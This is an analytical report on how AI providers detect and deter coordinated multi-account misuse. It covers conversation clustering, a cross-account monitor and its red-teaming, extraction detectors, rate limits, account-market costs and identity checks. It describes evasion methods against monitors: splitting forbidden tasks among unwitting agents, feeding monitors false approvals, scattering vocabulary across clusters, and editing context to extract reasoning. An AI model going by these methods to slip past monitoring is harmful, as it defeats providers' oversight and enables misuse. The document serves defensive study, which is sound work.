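Operators can buy a different card, email address and connection for every account. The accounts in one of Alibaba's pools used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and proxies in private homes. But Anthropic found that the campaign's software inserted the same fixed prompt into every request, which a provider can detect with an exact text match. For requests that vary, a provider can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Grouping these lists produces clusters of similar conversations, called content clusters, which may include many unrelated users.

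Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) first uses a language model to extract a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. It then turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model gives each group a title and summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

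Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were a coordinated spam network. Clio also found accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. In several cases the wording varied too much for a simple text match to find them. Staff investigated each group before removing any accounts.

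Clio can also show where a provider is flagging innocent people. Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé and job-application advice, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. A provider looking for job fraud could examine such groups of conversations before adding a detector that sends reviewers even more conversations from honest applicants.

Clio is less useful for rare misuse, because it looks for patterns that recur in many conversations. It also processes stored conversations in batches, so an attack may be over by the time a batch is ready.

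### Comparing conversations as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares each request with other users' conversations before letting it through. (Brown also led the benchmark of fifty biosecurity questions described earlier.) It works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
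2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with the centre of every existing content cluster.
3. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The system merges clusters that keep attracting the same conversations.
4. Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious conversations, ranked by score and with duplicates removed.
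5. A second language model reads the current conversation alongside the most suspicious ones in the buffer. This happens if the current score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions. In the second case, the highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, and several conversations must each be moderately suspicious.
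6. The second model allows or refuses the request.

Step 3 makes the method fast enough for live traffic. For example, if a million stored conversations are grouped into 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Step 5 lets several weak signals from different accounts trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The second model is instructed to treat a pattern across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions a security flaw.

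### How much the comparison helped

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on an attack spread across accounts. A weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and gave small jobs to GPT-5.2 agents that weren't told the overall goal. Each agent had a fresh context to represent a separate account. The tasks were hard challenges from security competitions, which the test's policy treated as forbidden. The weak model solved none of ten challenges alone and 37% with the agents' help. GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% alone and no more when it delegated disguised jobs to the same agents, so spreading the work helped only an operator without a capable model.

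At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of the distributed attacks, but nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation. Brown and colleagues then mixed the attacks into recordings of coding and web agents doing ordinary work, with ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

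| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

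The last two rows show the most practical benefit. The monitor interrupts half as many honest users while catching the same share of campaigns. But even 1.47% is a high rate for outright refusals, since it means interrupting about 400 conversations in a test with 27,200 harmless ones. A provider could instead send these cases to its review queue, though that would add to reviewers' workload and might let an attack finish before anyone reviews it.

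Brown and colleagues also report that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier, with the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection falling from 37.2 to 25.4. However, they counted each missed campaign as detected at its end, and both monitors missed far more than 1% of campaigns. The 99th percentile therefore probably depends more on which long attacks each monitor missed than on how quickly it caught the rest.

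About 99% of requests took little longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the second model never read them. The delay falls on the other 1%, which are unlikely to come from a random selection of users, since a security researcher's legitimate work will often end up in a suspicious cluster.

### Why harmless traffic erodes the advantage

The paper reports that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In its table, the gap in the share of campaigns caught is still about eleven percentage points when harmless traffic outnumbers misuse a hundred to one. But keeping the catch rate near 85% requires refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations at that ratio, up from roughly 3% at ten to one.

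Harmless conversations crowd out harmful ones, as they do in a buffer for a single account. Suppose a content cluster contains ten pieces of an attack, 1% of its harmless conversations look just as suspicious, and a second model reads the 20 highest-scoring conversations. If the cluster has 100 harmless conversations, one looks like the attack, and the top 20 include all ten harmful pieces. If it has 10,000, a hundred look like the attack, and the top 20 include only about two of the harmful pieces. The sum of the highest scores also rises in every busy cluster, so the provider has to raise the threshold or call the second model constantly. Narrower clusters would contain less harmless traffic but would be more likely to separate the pieces of an attack.

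Detection is probably harder in real traffic than in any part of this test. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations is ten times the highest that Brown and colleagues tried.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, knowing fully how it worked and using a dashboard that showed its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities, and exposed two weaknesses. Changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack across neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous conversations could stay in a buffer too long and cause false alarms. So the researchers made the system consult several related clusters for each request, and removed duplicates from the buffers before ranking them.

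The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to feed it false approvals, and all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants and leave similar attempts under different identities. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but the length of a single conversation made little difference after the first few thousand words. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Attackers who adapt have beaten earlier stateful detectors, so a provider should expect this one to need repeated testing.

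### Testing a whole window of traffic

A campaign to copy a model may contain no suspicious conversations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes how to detect one from a change in the overall mix of requests. The detector collects 1,500 requests, from one account or many, and compares their embeddings with those of past normal traffic. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity among the new requests, plus the average similarity among the normal ones, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same mix, the result is close to zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

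Across fourteen pairs of attack and normal data, the test raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal windows. It caught every window in which an attacker sent at least a quarter of the requests, 93.7% of windows when the share was a tenth, and 59% when it was a twentieth. The test needs a lot of traffic. In a separate experiment on five of the pairs, where an attacker sent a twentieth of the requests, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100. It also needs clean reference data. When attack requests made up 5% of the reference sample, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7% because normal traffic no longer matched the sample.

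The normal traffic in this test did not change over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran the same kind of test on real chat logs, where users' interests shift from week to week. The threshold was set for 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of campaigns that asked generated mathematics questions from 50 accounts, while monitors that judged one account at a time caught at most 1%.

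According to Khilar, coordinated campaigns are hard to detect because ordinary users coordinate too. Students send the same homework questions, and companies run one template from several accounts. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive harmless group. Khilar therefore compares the direction in which accounts depart from normal topics and ignores the distance. Adding ordinary requests to an account reduces the distance but mostly leaves the direction unchanged. In 17 weeks of data not used to design the method, it caught all the unpadded mathematics campaigns and 50 to 96% of those padded with ordinary requests, with a false alarm rate of about 2% or less.

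The operator's accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in each window, a far higher share than a large provider would see. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near their target. The detectors also can't distinguish copying a model from testing one. In an earlier run, groups that sent a standard set of test questions from three or ten accounts triggered one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did.

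Using content to find linked accounts worked much better when the provider already knew some of the links. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100% of the full set. This result is optimistic because it assumes that the provider knows the campaign's size and can choose the best threshold in hindsight. Still, it suggests that providers could use account data to find a campaign's first accounts and content to find the rest.

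### From a distorted total to the accounts behind it

When traffic in some interval looks abnormal, the provider has to find out which accounts caused it. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes scoring each interval, without using account identities, by how far its overall distribution differs from normal. The system subtracts the difference expected by chance, so an ordinary interval scores zero on average. It then adds the interval's score to the total of every account that took part, once for each action. Accounts that keep appearing in distorted intervals build up high totals, while the positive and negative scores of an honest account that is always active tend to cancel out.

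They tested the rule by adding artificial manipulation to historical Amazon reviews. When every manipulating account acted only once, the AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing. When fewer accounts performed the same manipulation and each acted repeatedly, the AUC rose to 0.797. In a stricter comparison, each manipulating account was paired with an honest account that had exactly the same activity. Counting actions could not distinguish the two, but the rule did so with an AUC of 0.744.

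For an AI provider, an interval might be an hour of requests on one subject, though nobody has shown that the rule works on such traffic. The method might suit a relay that keeps a pool of accounts running for weeks, but it doesn't apply to accounts that an operator uses once and discards.

### Pooling weak evidence

Once a provider has linked accounts, it can combine evidence too weak to act on individually. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless accounts' scores follow a normal curve and that misuse raises the average score by 0.2 standard deviations. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average would flag 1% of harmless accounts and only 1.7% of misused ones.

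The provider can also average the scores of n accounts. If the scores are independent, averaging reduces random variation by a factor of √n, so the shift becomes 0.2√n in units of the remaining variation. For 400 accounts the shift is 4, well above the threshold of 2.33, and the provider detects the cluster about 95% of the time. If half the accounts are innocent, the shift falls to 2 and the detection rate falls to 37%.

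| Accounts in the cluster | Really the operator's | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 200 | 69% |
| 400 | 400 | 95% |
| 400 | 200 | 37% |

Adding 200 innocent people to a correct cluster of 200 thus cuts detection from 69% to 37%. If the provider still detects the mixed cluster, it risks banning those people too. A larger cluster is better only if most of the added links are right.

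The calculation also assumes that harmless accounts' scores vary independently, but those of students doing the same homework are correlated. If the scores within harmless clusters had a correlation of 0.01, the 400-account test would wrongly flag about 15% of those clusters instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate would reduce detection of the operator's 400 accounts from 95% to about 30%, if their scores had the same correlation. A provider therefore needs to set its thresholds using real groups of harmless accounts, because accounts drawn at random would lack the correlation that causes the false alarms.

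### Taking a relay account apart

Relays create the opposite problem, because many people share one account. If one of a relay account's twelve customers is misusing the model, averaging all the conversations reduces a shift of 0.2 to less than 0.02 (again an illustration).

The provider therefore needs to divide the account's conversations by customer before judging them. One customer's conversations tend to share a language, working hours, project names and software settings, so the provider can group conversations by these features and judge each group as if it were a separate account. Grouping conversations by content across accounts also helps, because a relay may send one customer's requests through many accounts. The monitor built by Brown and colleagues groups conversations rather than accounts, so it could bring these requests together even if nobody had detected the relay.

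Dividing a shared account's activity into separate customers is a guess. It can split one person with varied interests into three customers, or treat two chemists as one. Reviewers need to see which features produced each group, and should be cautious about a case that depends on joining two groups. End-user identifiers make the division much more reliable when the shared account belongs to an honest company.

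Relays are also hard to find from content. In the Moonshot case, each relay account forwarded about six customer requests a day. Khilar points out that if such requests have the same statistical pattern as those of ordinary users, no monitor that looks only at requests can distinguish them. Account data is then the better evidence. The account behind the poxvirus application had a randomly generated email address and was created shortly before use. Both details are easy to check and don't depend on what any customer asked. Even when reselling is reason enough for a ban, the provider has to tell the customers apart if it wants to report a dangerous one to the authorities or avoid blaming the others.

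### What a provider can't see

Zero data retention removes much of the content these methods need. Tamkin and colleagues excluded some trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts from Clio, even in safety investigations. The provider can still link accounts through payments and connections, and it can score each request while processing it. But online monitoring stores text in buffers, so the provider would need the customer's permission to keep them. Anthropic's newer customer-controlled storage option would not by itself let the provider compare a customer's requests with those of other customers. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the platform's researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

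Privacy law limits what a provider may do with its records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but a company may use only the personal data it needs for it. The regulation also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which might include banning a person whose job depends on the account. Replacing card numbers with hashes makes a leak less harmful, but the hashes generally remain personal data if the provider can use them to single out a customer. A company that uses an account graph therefore needs to document why it uses each link, how long it keeps the link and how a person can challenge the result.

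When developers also sell their models through cloud platforms, the evidence about an operator can be split between companies. According to Anthropic, relays spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds. The cloud company may know who paid and where they connected from, while the model's developer may know little more than which cloud customer sent the request. An operator with accounts on both the developer's API and a cloud platform can look like two unrelated small customers.

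Work divided among AI providers is even harder to reconstruct. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's records lacked the most revealing requests. Zhipu used another American company's model to solve hacking challenges and Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each provider could correctly link all of an operator's accounts on its own service and still misjudge the purpose of the work, which is one reason for companies to share indicators.

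### How much of users' conversations to compare

The argument for wider analysis is that some misuse can't be detected any other way. No single conversation in the spam network that Clio found broke a rule, and an operator with enough money can give each account its own card, device and address. Automated comparison can also protect privacy in one respect, because staff read conversations from a few suspicious groups instead of a random sample. It can also protect honest users from classifiers that wrongly flag them, as it did for people seeking résumé advice.

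The drawback is that the provider has to process everyone's conversations to find a few operators, and people tell AI models about their health, employers and politics. The safeguards are also weaker for safety work, where the stakes for users are highest. For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues turn off both protections and allow results to be traced to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see them. They also acknowledge that someone could use a system like Clio to violate civil liberties, and that it could reveal sensitive facts about a community without naming anyone in it.

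Summaries may also be unsafe to share. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output. Khilar warns that pooling all users' requests into one statistic can let information leak indirectly.

A broad search also turns up much activity that doesn't concern the provider. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had possible military uses, so the search had some value. But if a government pressed for similar searches, they could easily extend to journalists or political activists, and the technology would work equally well on them.

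The evidence better supports comparing content after account data has raised a suspicion than searching all traffic for unknown groups. The provider can then use content to find the rest of a network it has partly identified, and the comparison involves far fewer people's conversations. Searching all traffic is easier to defend for bulk misuse, which leaves strong patterns, than for a rare task split into a few pieces. It is also easier to defend if software does most of the comparing, the provider deletes intermediate results quickly, and staff must record a reason before opening a conversation. To check whether the wider search is worth the intrusion, the provider can count the confirmed networks it finds that account data had missed and the innocent people whose conversations staff read.

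## Setting rate limits and making new accounts expensive

A rate limit doesn't require anyone to read a conversation or judge a user's intent, and it keeps working when the review queue is full. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's corresponding page both give preventing abuse and sharing capacity fairly as reasons for their limits. However, a limit that protects the servers can be far too high to slow an operator with thousands of accounts.

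### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, an algorithm in which each request uses up a permit. (The permits are called tokens, but they are unrelated to the word fragments that a model reads.) Suppose a bucket holds up to 60 permits and gains one per second. When it is empty, the system rejects further requests. A customer with a full bucket can send 60 requests at once and then one per second, so the maximum in any period of t seconds is 60 + t. That allows 120 requests in a minute and 86,460 in a day.

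The size of the bucket limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the long-run total. The starting level also matters when accounts are disposable. If a bucket holds 1,000 permits and gains 1,000 a day (again an illustration), a new account that starts with a full bucket can send 2,000 requests on its first day, while one that starts with a nearly empty bucket can send only about 1,000. In this example, starting new accounts with nearly empty buckets would roughly halve the requests an operator gets from accounts that last a day, and a customer who stays for a year would hardly notice.

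Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 to 4,000 requests per minute, depending on the model. Even at 1,000 per minute, three accounts could have sent all of Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day. The tier's spending cap of $500 a month is much stricter. An account that sent 860 requests a day for a month would exceed it if the average request cost more than about two cents. But the cap applies to a calendar month, so an account that sent requests at the same rate for only five days could spend almost twelve cents on each. A daily cap would constrain disposable accounts better.

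Both companies also limit how fast a customer's traffic can grow. Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its recent peak by a fixed amount each minute. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic can still grow tenfold in an hour and a half, so the limit would barely delay a campaign that runs for weeks.

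### What to count, and for whom

| What the limit counts | Misuse it constrains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Collecting many short answers | One request can contain several tasks |
| Output tokens | Copying long answers or reasoning | Also restricts honest programmers |
| Sessions open at once | Many customers sharing an account | Customers can take turns |
| Requests on a sensitive topic | Slow work in a dangerous field | Misses parts that seem unrelated to the topic |

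OpenAI advises customers who reach their request limit before their token limit to combine several tasks in one request. For distillation, output tokens are the better measure, because the operator wants the answers. Input tokens are less useful. Anthropic's input limits mostly exclude text cached from an earlier request, which benefits a campaign that sends the same long prompt every time.

A cap on simultaneous sessions can miss relays because the average number of open sessions equals the arrival rate multiplied by the duration. If each request took a minute (an illustrative figure), an account that spread 860 requests evenly over a day would average 0.6 open sessions, fewer than an honest programmer running three agents.

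Topic limits are the most relevant to split tasks. A question about growing a virus may be harmless, but it is obviously about virology, so a classifier can count it without deciding whether it is dangerous. The provider could then allow everyone a few such requests a day and ask heavier users to explain their work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their main limits to organisations, so a customer can get a new allowance by opening another organisation but not by creating more API keys. A shared limit for each payment card would help only if an operator reuses cards. A shared limit for a whole cluster of linked accounts is stronger. Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts, each allowed 1,000 requests a day. If the provider links 900 of them and makes those share one allowance, the operator's capacity falls from a million requests a day to 101,000. To get the same result without linking accounts,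 the provider would have to cut every customer's limit to about 100 requests a day. But if it wrongly linked 5,000 students through their university's network address, they would share 1,000 requests a day, or one per student every five days.

The AI provider usually can't set limits for the individual users of a customer's product. OpenAI therefore recommends that its customers set these limits themselves, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

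### Requests per account in real campaigns

Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to calculate averages for four campaigns.

| Operator | Traffic | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
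| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Suppose that a chat user sends 50 messages a day and a programmer's agents make 2,000 requests. A daily limit of 500 would restrict the programmer and Alibaba's accounts but not the chat user. A limit of 200 would also restrict Zhipu's accounts. Xiaomi's and Moonshot's accounts each sent fewer requests than the chat user, so no limit that ordinary people would tolerate could have slowed them. Even Alibaba could have adapted to a limit of 500 by using 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500, and one of its two pools already had nearly 5,000.

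These averages probably understate how much the busiest accounts did. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and any pool may have included idle accounts. Zhipu's figure covers a single pipeline, but Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same period. If the 273 accounts carried all of them, each would have averaged about 1,100 a day. Moonshot's figure counts only the customer requests it forwarded. Its total of 23 million exchanges over three months would come to about 46 a day for each of the 5,380 accounts.

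The choice of accounts matters even more. In its June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to almost 25,000 Alibaba accounts. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. At the peak rate, an account would reach that total in less than a day and a half, so many of the accounts must have been mostly idle, short-lived or much slower than those on the peak day.

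A daily limit would have been more useful against the busy relay account behind the poxvirus application. But the application took about an hour, so the customer might have finished before the account reached its limit.

### What the accounts cost an operator

An operator who wants to send Q requests a day under a limit of r per account needs Q/r accounts. If each account costs c and lasts L days, replacing the accounts costs (Q/r)(c/L) a day. The table uses illustrative numbers for a million requests a day.

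| Situation | Accounts in use | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests per account, $5 each, five-day life | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Limit cut to 100 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Limit cut to 100, but accounts last 20 days | 10,000 | $2,500 |
| Original limit, one-day life | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Original limit, $30 per account | 1,000 | $6,000 |

The third row shows why a lower limit may achieve less than the formula suggests. A less active account is harder to notice, so it may last longer. The operator also runs ten times as many accounts, which could produce ten times as many flags for reviewers unless the provider groups them. But an operator with 10,000 accounts has more chances to make a mistake that links them.

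The model leaves out what the operator pays for the answers. At two cents each, a million answers a day cost $20,000, and the accounts in the first row add only $1,000, or 5%. Cutting the limit tenfold would raise the operator's total daily bill from $21,000 to $30,000, which a large company could easily afford. An operator who uses stolen cards or free credit pays only for the accounts, so the same cut would raise the bill tenfold. Rate limits therefore work better against people who steal access than against well-funded developers who pay for it.

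Account fees barely affect small tasks. If a task needs 12 requests, an operator who uses a new $5 account for each one pays at most $60. Raising that cost to $6,000 would require charging $500 per account, which would also drive away most honest customers.

### Where the accounts come from

A price of $5 is plausible but uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found a Claude subscription reselling for about $9 a month when Anthropic charged $20. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the supply chain behind such offers. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and relays combine the accounts and sell access. Few participants control more than one or two stages, so a relay that loses its accounts can buy replacements within hours.

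Relays often charge 70 to 90% less than the official price. According to Qian, they divide one flat-rate subscription among several people, buy other customers' unused quotas, and exploit corporate and educational discounts. They also collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts. If an account costs less than $5 to open, the credit exceeds that cost, so c in the cost model is negative. Removing the credit could deter relays more than another sign-up check would, though students and hobbyists would lose a free trial.

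Some relays secretly substitute a cheaper model. Several Chinese developers described relays that make their real profit by selling users' conversations, but Qian could not verify how common this is. A relay with this income can afford more expensive accounts than its prices suggest.

Google has observed state-linked groups using similar methods. One suspected Chinese group tried to use a program that registers premium AI accounts, passes the phone check and immediately cancels the subscription. Another group pooled accounts from several AI companies.

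The payment company Stripe has unusually broad data on sign-ups because it works with many AI businesses. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch, a head of product at Stripe, says that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network are linked to multi-account abuse. A Stripe representative interviewed by Every put what sounds like the same measure at about 7%. The two figures may use different dates or definitions. Stripe also sells a product that blocks these sign-ups, so it benefits from making the problem look large.

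Neither figure measures how common dangerous misuse is, because many of these people just want another free trial and the companies range from voice services to app builders. Individual companies can also differ greatly from the average. Fortune (2026) reports that one Stripe client's conversion rate rose from one potential customer in 25 to one in three after the client blocked fraudulent accounts. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the client blocked 88% of its sign-ups.

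Free-trial abuse seems to be growing, though it is hard to tell how fast. Stripe told Fortune that it had more than doubled in six months. Lin and Wang (2026) report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, but better detection may explain part of that increase.

Operators who steal an established customer's access avoid sign-up checks and get that customer's higher limits. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen API key for about three weeks. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for someone else's use and an organisation that owed nearly $1 million. Anthropic lets customers set their own spending limits, which would cap such losses. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation that found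 resellers also sending requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. The company then has to limit each visitor's requests, because the AI provider sees only an honest customer's account.

### Phone and payment checks

Phone checks raise the price of accounts. For a study described in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014), researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from criminals and examined another 300,000. The slides for the same study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), report that verified accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones. Google disabled 68% of the purchased accounts within a month.

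Then merchants discovered they could get free internet phone numbers, and the price of verified accounts fell by 30 to 40%. Google blocked some of these numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level, though the merchants moved to different phone companies. Thomas and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices as an early warning that a defence is failing. An AI provider can do this for its own accounts, and can also buy a few to learn how merchants make them.

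The same study found that merchants typically controlled a phone number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for ordinary users. A provider could therefore add a cheap check by sending a second code a few days after sign-up, which many bulk-registered accounts would fail. Honest users who had lost or changed their phones would need another way to pass the check.

Phone verification is still cheap to fake in some countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that a fake verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia. It attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. If a provider accepts numbers from every country, operators of fake accounts can buy them wherever they are cheapest. Rejecting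 numbers from the countries where they are cheap would exclude many honest people there.

An AI provider can instead look for low-quality phone numbers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, mostly because platforms recognise virtual SIM cards. At $0.26 per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first seller's numbers and $0.29 with the second's. OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP* says the company refuses landline and internet numbers because of their association with fraud. This policy also shuts out people who have no mobile phone.

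Payment checks cost operators more if each account needs its own card, but stolen and virtual cards make the checks less effective. The checks also exclude people without a bank card. Stripe says its system reduces fraudulent free trials by 42% with 95% precision. If 42% of attempts fail, an operator needs about 1.7 attempts for each success. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports that Stripe blocked 3.3 million risky sign-ups for eight AI businesses in one month. At the same precision, about 165,000 of those sign-ups would have been legitimate.

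Requiring payment in advance would prevent customers from running up bills they never intend to pay. Fortune describes new systems that charge for AI use as it happens, which would do the same. Neither would deter an operator who is willing to pay.

### Limits that rise with an account's history

Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raise them automatically as they build up a history. OpenAI raises limits as an organisation buys more credit. Neither company documents how much abuse this prevents, but the cost model suggests the effect could be large. If new accounts could send only 50 requests a day in their first week, an account that lasts five days would yield 250 requests instead of 5,000. This would raise the cost of sending a million requests a day from $1,000 to $20,000 without affecting established customers.

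Operators can respond by opening accounts early and leaving them unused until the limits rise. A record of normal use and successful payments is therefore a better basis for raising limits than age alone. Purchases are a weaker basis, because a thief can make them with a stolen card until the owner or bank notices. Accounts taken from honest customers already have a good history.

The burden falls on new customers with urgent or large projects, such as a start-up launching a product or a researcher who needs 10,000 answers for an experiment. Anthropic lets organisations ask for higher limits, but someone has to review these requests, and operators can apply too.

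A provider can also withhold a feature from new accounts. Distillers sometimes edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering what comes before that reasoning. This restriction probably inconveniences far fewer people than a lower overall limit would, but it makes older accounts more valuable to distillers.

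### Identity checks triggered by suspicion

If Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. It asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for details such as their legal name. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to pass checks before using some advanced models. Singh (2025) reports that one person's ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations won't qualify.

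The 90-day rule may matter more than the check itself. In the first row of the cost table, the operator replaces 200 accounts a day, so it would need 18,000 people over 90 days if every account required a different person's ID. If the provider checks only suspicious accounts, the operator needs far fewer people, because it can abandon any account that the provider challenges and pay only to replace it.

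There is little evidence so far that identity checks have raised relays' prices. Anthropic began the checks in April 2026, and Qian found relays still charging about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the price ChinaTalk reported in 2025. This comparison is weak because the checks were new and selective, and relays can cover higher costs by selling conversations or substituting models.

Qian describes sellers passing identity checks with forged documents, deepfakes and real people, whom agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit. The evidence for recruitment comes from informal conversations and desk research, but it has a precedent in Cambodia and Kenya, where merchants sold iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project for less than $30 each. If a verified Claude account cost $30, the million-request campaign would cost $6,000 a day, but the 12-request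 task would still cost at most $360. Someone could later use the recruited people's faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

At the 0.1% false-positive rate used earlier for 10 million accounts, reviewers would spend about 1,670 hours a week on false flags. Sending flagged users to an automated identity check would save much of this time, but it would mean asking almost 10,000 innocent people a week for their documents. The system also couldn't distinguish a user who refuses out of concern for privacy from an operator who can't comply, and a genuine ID doesn't show that the person's requests are harmless.

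ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* says an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents for Anthropic. Student cards and employee badges don't qualify. This leaves out people without official photo ID, and a dissident or a journalist may have good reasons not to provide it. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer who had used an ID to verify a personal account couldn't then verify a business account older than ChatGPT. The advice was to try an ID that had not already verified another organisation, or wait 90 days. To avoid such cases, a provider needs a human appeal route and a way to verify an organisation without relying on one employee.

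### Vetted access for sensitive fields

Some capabilities can do serious harm in a dozen answers, so the price of an ordinary account hardly matters. A provider can instead restrict these capabilities to people who have shown they need them, for example with a laboratory's registration, a named supervisor and a description of the project. An operator can't easily buy this evidence in bulk, and the provider can check it more carefully because far fewer people apply.

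Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. Its classifiers often can't distinguish medical development from weapons development based on a technical request. Two of the cases involved redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the classifiers allowed most of the work, as intended.

The evidence that restricting access works is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the public can't use. A researcher working on bird flu in an unsupported country used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because stronger safeguards blocked such work on more capable models. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards thus reduced the help the researcher received but didn't stop the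 research.

Restrictions can also push people elsewhere, as they did with the chikungunya platform. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Vetted access therefore works best when every provider with a comparable model requires it.

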